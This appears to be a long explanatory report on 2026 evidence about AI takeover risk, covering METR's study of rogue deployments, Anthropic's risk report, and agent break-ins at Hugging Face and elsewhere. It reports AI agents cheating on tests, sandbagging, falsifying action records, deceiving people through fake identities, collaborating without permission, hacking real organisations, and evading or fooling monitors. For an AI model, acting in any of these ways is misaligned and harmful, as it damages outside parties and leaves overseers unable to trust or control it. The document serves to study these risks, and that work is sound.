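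Few other projects are so easy to divide among agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They do worse when they work as equals over long periods, with different goals and nobody in charge. A secret campaign against people would be even harder to divide, because one careless agent could expose the rest. But poor coordination is not a reliable safeguard, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without anyone planning it.

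### Models that underperform on purpose

All these techniques assume that the model is trying to succeed. A model might instead deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. These results suggest that sandbagging can happen in practice. Extra tools and computing time may not help, because the model can hold back with those too.

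Fine-tuning might bring out hidden ability, because it changes the model's behaviour directly. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough. When the researchers had no examples but could score the model's answers, rewarding it for better ones often worked too.

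Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples, which could be a serious problem if a model's hidden ability exceeds anything people can demonstrate. These models also underperformed only because researchers had trained them to. Fine-tuning might work less well on a model that held back to avoid restrictions and understood what the fine-tuning was for.

### How large a safety margin a test needs

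Davidson and colleagues recommend that a developer leave a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the capability level the developer considers dangerous. The right size for the buffer depends largely on how the developer tested the model.

The margin can be fairly small if the developer has fine-tuned the model well for the kind of task being tested and testers have increased the computing budget until the score stopped rising. METR's eight-point gain is the best direct evidence for this, although it comes from GPT-4. If the developer has never trained the model for such tasks, the jump from 5% to 30% is more relevant, and a prudent margin would be about one model generation, the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

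For hacking tests with a small budget, even that margin may be too small. A model that seems limited to two-hour tasks may be able to do 14-hour ones with a larger budget, so a developer who wants to stop short of a dangerous level would need at least a sevenfold margin. A better solution is to test with larger budgets and publish the whole curve of performance against budget. Testers can rarely spend as much as OpenAI did on Navier–Stokes, but they can use the curve to estimate what a rich company or a government might achieve.

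The margin should also be wider for models that anyone can download. A company that keeps the weights private can retest the model when a new technique appears, and can restrict or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the original margin has to cover every technique found later.

For takeover, the most important ability is planning against people who fight back, and none of these experiments measured how much it improves with better techniques. Extra computing time might improve this planning less than it improves hacking, because feedback is slower and mistakes are harder to undo. Testers have no curve for this ability, so they have to set the margin by judgement.

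## What assessments of the 2026 models found

Few tests measure how well an AI system would plan against people trying to stop it. METR came fairly close to measuring this in early 2026, when it studied what the most capable agents inside AI companies could do without permission and whether the companies would catch them.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The companies also shared unpublished information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was improving. METR studied internal models because a company can use a new model for its own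 research before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

The central question was whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make a program faster. The agent uses the researcher's account to start several more agents on a company server, and they keep working after the researcher has gone home. If nobody knows about them, they are a rogue deployment, even if they only work on the same program, aren't seeking power, and never leave the company's computers. People can't supervise or switch off agents they don't know about, so a rogue deployment could lead to something much worse.

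METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

METR thought only very small deployments were possible. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the findings, an agent at Anthropic might have obtained enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. Cotra, who led the work with Hjalmar Wijk, imagines far larger deployments in the first step of the route to AI takeover she describes.

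### Good at engineering, bad at hiding

METR judged the agents' abilities from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and evidence of how the companies used them. The agents did best when they could easily check their progress. They could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, such as rebuilding a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. This kind of work suits them because an agent can compare the new program's behavior with the original's and keep fixing the differences.

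An agent can't learn to hide from investigators by trial and error, since its first failed attempt may expose it. METR found the agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, collected 32 strategies for subverting its monitoring, half of which were effective. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than guess when asked to identify the effective ones. Devising a good strategy is presumably harder than recognising one.

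Some failures came from elementary mistakes. Models often tried to hide text from the AI systems monitoring them by writing it in Base64, a standard encoding that those systems could read just as easily. Agents also gave excuses that didn't make sense, or drew attention to their own sabotage by checking whether it had worked.

The models may have recognised the good strategies and hidden this, as an AI system that planned to evade monitoring might. But their poor judgement was probably real, because they also did badly where they had no obvious reason to hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and in four runs it made nothing. In an experiment by Andon Labs, an AI manager of a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop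 for three days.

### Why an agent might try

An agent could start a rogue deployment without a grand ambition. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. On one difficult programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. AI companies report much lower rates, which 80,000 Hours explains by noting that cheating becomes this common only when tasks are very hard or impossible.

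In one case, Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit. Opus noted that the scoring program would check only the final output, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. Agents often have a limited budget of computing power, and 80,000 Hours considers this the main reason an agent of mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment, because more computing power would improve its chances of finishing the task.

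Another model obtained the answers to its test and submitted a worse answer, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal the cheating. This was a more sensible way to conceal something than writing in Base64, so the agents' skill at stealth was uneven too.

METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. An agent that only aims to finish a task has little reason to keep a hidden deployment going afterwards. Agents with such limited aims can still do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were only trying to cheat on a test, but they still broke into another company.

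### What stood in the way

Agents at AI companies could usually use the same tools as the employee they worked for, including tools for starting jobs on company servers. The models' weights had stronger protection, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people had to approve access, so an agent could not have reached the weights through one employee's account alone.

During his weeks at Anthropic, Rein tested the software that monitors the company's agents by acting as a hostile model. He could disable or fool it with modest effort. Anthropic fixed problems as he found them, but he suspected others remained.

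Rein had an advantage over the models because the monitors did not see his reasoning. METR concluded that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. The companies' most capable models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and a monitor can read it. METR checked information about each model's design and found that none could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it out. A company could lose this protection by changing the design, or by training a model to produce reasoning that merely looks harmless.

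Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a rogue Claude within a few days, or at most weeks. Even a poor monitor gets many chances to catch an agent, because the agent has to take a lot of actions to achieve anything significant. If a monitor has an independent 2% chance of flagging each harmful action, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such actions (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). That reasoning fails if a single flaw lets an agent avoid the monitor entirely. Rein found flaws that serious, but the models of the time were very bad at using them, even with his help.

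### How much weight METR's finding can bear

METR asked only about rogue deployments, not about more indirect ways of undermining human control. For example, an agent could keep doing its assigned work while quietly influencing how the company trains its next model. That would not count as a rogue deployment, because people know the agent is running.

The assessment had also ended two months before METR published the finding in May, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

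The companies had some control over what readers saw. They could not veto the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn without METR revealing it, and those that stayed could remove or anonymise their own information. METR was fairly reluctant to object to these redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

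These terms probably made the report more favorable to the companies. They are less likely to have changed the main finding, which was unflattering. METR also stated that, except where noted in the report, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of its own models. The section on misalignment concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and a more powerful internal model called Model 2. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

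Anthropic's assessment covers some of the indirect dangers that METR had left out. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes the concern as sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. Anthropic thinks that in the near term such sabotage could most plausibly happen inside a major AI company, where models might manipulate their successors' training or the evidence people use to judge whether the models are safe.

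The argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means that they are not very good at doing harm unnoticed. Anthropic then considers several kinds of misalignment, or behaviour and goals that the developers did not intend, including pervasive misalignment, which would affect what a model does in most situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some.

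| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Deliberately engineered by someone | Risk is low | No separate claim |

Anthropic also claims to have considered enough of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, notes that the company worked out this argument more formally than its arguments about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons.

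Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards when misalignment is both hidden and pervasive, so its case depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely. As evidence, Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. From each of these separately, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

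Weak findings can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. For example, four independent findings that each halved the odds of hidden misalignment would together reduce them by a factor of 16. But these findings might not be independent. If a model recognised tests and behaved well during them, that would undermine the test results, and if earlier models had done the same, Anthropic's experience with them would be misleading too. Anthropic acknowledges that models may be aware of tests more often than it believes.

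Anthropic lists three other limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Stronger covert capabilities would weaken the argument most, because they would also make the safeguards less reliable. METR's evidence of poor stealth offers some outside support for Anthropic's view of covert capabilities, but it comes from models the company was using in March.

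Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review may well uncover mistakes in an argument, but it is weak independent evidence about whether people should trust models like Claude.

Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change. Anthropic had already described the risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models" (quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*).

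Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August assessment moderately reassuring overall, on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Outside reviewers can test that assumption only if they see more than the company's own account. METR's first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on October 20 and relied entirely on the internal version of that account, so the reviewers could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not check the underlying evidence.

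Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR reports that its conclusions did not change during the company's checks. METR had seen more material in March for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other materials for that review. METR found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis.

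### A threshold for automated research

The August assessment also considers what might happen if AI systems did much of the work of developing AI. Their capabilities could then improve so fast that every other danger would arrive sooner. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this, which the company considers met in either of two cases:

- its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five
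- the pace of AI progress increases dramatically, probably because of automated research

In the second case, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at twice the rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, since that doesn't necessarily double the progress.

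METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the earlier February version of the report, concluded that the evidence did not adequately support a risk rating of "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. This was a criticism of the evidence, so the rating might still have been right.

In August Anthropic rated the risk as low and said its models had not met the threshold. But it was less confident than before, according to a report carried by Webull, because models had begun to do so well on its most concrete tests that the scores no longer measured further improvement.

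In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly increased research speed, but had less than doubled it. The private version was less definite (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

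In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because a company can be improving its models very quickly before any of them is capable of causing a catastrophe.

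Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR gathered its evidence over eleven weeks at Anthropic, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, without AI's contribution, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

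The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

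According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid revealing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

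*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz draws the more alarming conclusion that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better versions of themselves, might be less than a year away, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation. This goes well beyond METR's estimate, which concerns well-specified tasks and so doesn't show that models are improving equally fast at the strategic judgement they lacked in March.

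Anthropic soon changed its position, announcing in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this by counting expected as well as observed progress.

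At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed records of critical development work, systematic tests of the models' alignment, and outside review of its risk assessments. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop development when the threshold is met.

### Models released since July

Anthropic and OpenAI have released several models since METR studied rogue deployments. Most of METR's published checks of them have examined whether the models could speed up or automate AI research, which is a different question from whether they could hide from the people running them.

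METR (2026) published a summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests, such as an open-ended research task and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final wording. An assessment this brief could hardly replace the March study of how agents behave inside a company.

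METR's November judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably cannot fully automate AI research also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. The judgement is evidence about whether models could replace Anthropic's researchers, but not about how much they are speeding up the researchers' work. Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models that month, and companies may already be using stronger ones internally.

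Nobody appears to have published a comparable assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its success in AISI's Zero Energy test is evidence about its capabilities, but doesn't show how the model would behave during ordinary work at OpenAI or whether the company's monitoring would catch misbehavior.

METR tentatively planned to repeat its study of rogue deployments in late 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The best outside evidence that agents cannot keep a large rogue deployment hidden is therefore still based on models from March.

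## What the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents taking cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations outside the test. The attacks are more recent evidence than METR's spring assessment, and they involved live systems. But nobody designed them as experiments, so it takes some work to separate what the models could do from their tendency to cheat and from the opportunities testers left open.

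### The test OpenAI was running

The largest attack began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must use a known software flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The instructions warned agents that they would fail if they got in any other way. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the named flaw doesn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% are impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them.

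OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its released agents, and gave some agents much more computing time than customers get. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

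OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal OpenAI service. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing this again, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. OpenAI paused its cybersecurity tests, tightened access, and resumed the tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

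### The attack

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the same message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

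The agents soon worked out which flags to submit. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym, which led them to expect that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Over the next two days, they worked together mostly on ways to fool that scorer. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest.

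The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, as agents looked for data on the site that could reveal how the scorer worked. Early on July 11, one of them found a way into the company's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that were already active on the message board. They gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code.

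Early accounts gave a simpler motive. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that the models were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's own report also describes agents searching for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that clues about the scorer seemed to matter more to the agents than solutions did, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

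The attack weakened greatly early on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process shut the agents down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the company's own research systems, where agents in later test runs had gained administrator access to a cluster of computers. Staff investigating the alert found evidence in the agents' files that pointed to Hugging Face. They stopped the test on July 20 and told the public the next day. By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all use of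 the research model.

OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended, even though the agents had made little effort to hide from people. METR had judged in the spring that agents could not conceal a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation. That may still have been true in July, but it offered little protection while nobody at OpenAI was investigating.

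OpenAI had launched the July agents and knew they were running, so they were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense. But OpenAI didn't know that the agents were talking to one another and attacking another company, and a count of authorised agents would not have revealed this.

### Skilled hacking and poor judgement

The incident is strong evidence of the agents' hacking ability. They found previously unreported flaws and went from a first foothold to administrator access in several parts of a real company's network in less than 13 hours. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said the agents had not invented a wholly new method. He thought they stood out for combining several vulnerabilities and persisting until they were inside a live system.

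The agents' coordination was more surprising. Within days they had set up personal mailboxes, rules for pausing one another's work, and digital signatures to prove who had sent a message. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had done work that traced back to assignments from one coordinator. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with a very long run.

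The teamwork was also uneven. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Others overwrote each other's work or posted under the wrong name. The investigators could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

The agents' whole project rested on a mistake. OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to defeat, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night. Instead they spent days trying to get around it and broke into a company for clues. By July 13 they still had no general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. They did break in, but they did not achieve what the break-in was for. This fits METR's finding that agents were much better at engineering than at strategy, although a person who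 had read the same paper might have made the same mistake.

The disclosed damage was small. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and it found no sign of tampering with its public models. But the limited damage reflects the agents' aims more than their ability. The 700 agents would have been just as skilled with a destructive goal, and an intruder with administrator access who wanted to destroy data could presumably have done much more harm.

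The agents' poor secrecy is similarly ambiguous. They left an enormous written record, including reasoning in which they openly discussed cheating. They falsified some records of their actions to deceive the scorer, but they didn't disguise their reasoning, which a scorer could also have read. They may have lacked the skill to hide better or, as Cotra thinks, had no reason to hide from people.

### Six days to investigate one week

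Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and almost everything they examined dated from July 7 to July 13. They did not study the incidents in May or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The later break-in is arguably more relevant to takeover, because a rogue deployment inside an AI company would need that kind of access. They were also not asked to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

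The records were not fully reliable. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified actions. All the falsification the investigators found was small in scale and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler cases. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the records for the investigators, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. Its analysis tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators worry that such errors made the agents look better intentioned than they were, and perhaps better organised. The basic facts are more certain, because OpenAI and Hugging Face could reconstruct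 the intrusion from their own systems.

OpenAI also set the dates and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say they noted anything else it held back that was important to their conclusions. Common Dreams quotes two critics who want a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony, as plane crash investigators can. By September the US Senate was looking into the breach, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI attributes the July attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The attack may have been rare, but the unauthorised messaging behind it evidently was not, since TechSpot also cites a Reuters report that agents had communicated without permission on more than ten other websites.

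### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It reported these cases on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth case among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

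| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
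| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library, where 15 systems installed it, and got into a security company's database |

These cases show less about the ability to escape than the OpenAI attack does, because the agents didn't have to break out. The same outside partner built all the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, while telling Claude that they were not. Each agent also worked alone, for between 10 and 34 hours, and none tried to conceal its actions.

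The Opus 4.6 incident dates from January 2026, six months before the much larger attack on Hugging Face, so the July attack probably wasn't the first of its kind. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had described it as the first that AI had "conceived, designed, and executed", but she was writing two days before Anthropic's disclosure (Toner 2026).

The Anthropic cases reveal more about what models are inclined to do, because the company could still run the models and test what changed their behaviour. Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, since Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was a simulation. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model usually continued, and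 it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, attacking much less often once researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring because the model kept attacking in most replays. The researchers also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Newer models can evidently be less prone to such actions without being worse at hacking, but an agent that attacks strangers in about 30% of tests still needs close supervision.

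### The British test

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July across seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and shut down every run within an hour.

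Cotra took some comfort from the July OpenAI agents' lack of interest in people, but doubted that it would last. The Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive people as soon as someone stood between it and its goal, though nobody had told it to. It targeted outsiders, not its supervisors, and it failed, so the case is still some way from the patient deception that a takeover might need.

Agents in the British test also cooperated without being told to. One posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Most of this behaviour came from an Anthropic model, so the way OpenAI trained its research model can't fully explain the cooperation at OpenAI.

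AISI found no harm to anyone, but it warns that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because technical barriers stopped the agents. It is also unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real. A mistake in some of the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve without breaking the rules, which may have encouraged the agents to break them. The mistake can't fully explain their behavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

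### What released products would have blocked

None of these agents had the full set of safeguards that comes with a commercial product. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions it uses for Codex, its coding agent. In preliminary experiments, attempts to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their previous rate. OpenAI also found that Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it checked. Anthropic reports that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the filters in one of its coding products would have blocked two of them.

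The companies ran these tests on their own safeguards, but the direction of the results is believable. The results are a good reason to think an ordinary customer's agent is unlikely to do what the July agents did. But they don't lower the estimate of what the models can do when somebody switches the safeguards off, as AI companies regularly do in testing.

Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident. Because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, the monitor treated this as true and judged that no harm was occurring. METR's spring assessment had counted readable reasoning among the main protections against a rogue agent. A model can weaken that protection without trying to hide anything if it misdescribes its situation, whether sincerely or because the description is convenient.

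Both companies have since tightened their testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that detects a model's attempt to escape a test, blocks it before it runs, and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests of unreleased models inside its own isolation software and found no model that had broken through to outside resources it was not supposed to reach. Better isolation of this kind would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents.

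### Whether the agents went rogue

Many experts objected to headlines saying that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Woodward told Scientific American. "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* reports that experts said the models pursued the goal people had given them, in ways nobody had foreseen. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

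The computer scientist Cal Newport blamed the attack on OpenAI's sloppiness. He argued that systems taking ExploitGym are built to get around restrictions and break into servers, so the attack was not evidence of a rogue agent or a surprising new capability.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is a fair description if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than a model with malicious goals. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

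The investigators' findings in August made Woodward's description harder to defend. The agents' instructions ruled out other routes to the flag, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. They joined in anyway, partly because they generally tended to help their "peers". Some gave up their own chance of passing to help other agents with a joint project that no person had set, which an agent that only did what it was asked would not have done. OpenAI itself calls them an "agent collective" that acted offensively without authorisation.

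Still, the collective's goals were its own only in a limited sense. The project grew out of the test, and the investigators found no sign that it ever became an attempt to gain lasting power. The agents may also have treated requests on the message board as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. AISI concluded that the agents in the British incident had also acted to complete the task it had set, although *Scientific American* ran the headline "AI agents went rogue again" when that incident became public.

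Breaking into Hugging Face took the same skill whether the agents were obeying, cheating or rebelling. The choice of word therefore affects the estimate of their propensity, and with it the remedy, but not the estimate of their ability. If Woodward and Newport are right, clearer instructions, solvable tasks and better isolation should prevent most repeats. If the agents had begun to put one another's projects ahead of their instructions, developers also have to change how they train agents.

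Newport's separate claim about capability is only half right. The individual hacking techniques may not have been surprising from models built to find security flaws. But Newport describes a single system carrying out a plan, and nobody had designed ExploitGym to test whether hundreds of separate agents could organise themselves. When Cotra and Amodei warn about larger and more capable groups, they extrapolate more from the agents' ability to organise than from the hacking.

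## How large a gain a takeover would require

A larger and more capable group of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face would be more dangerous, but writers disagree about what a takeover would require. Some think models would have to become far smarter than any person. Others think the outcome depends less on the models than on what people let them control.

### What level of ability is enough

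Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* assumes the largest gain. It defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field that matters. Such a system might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. In his takeover scenario, the system prepares in secret and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. One reason to think a takeover would require so large a gain is that a lone system would face billions of people who have armies, money and physical possession of its computers.

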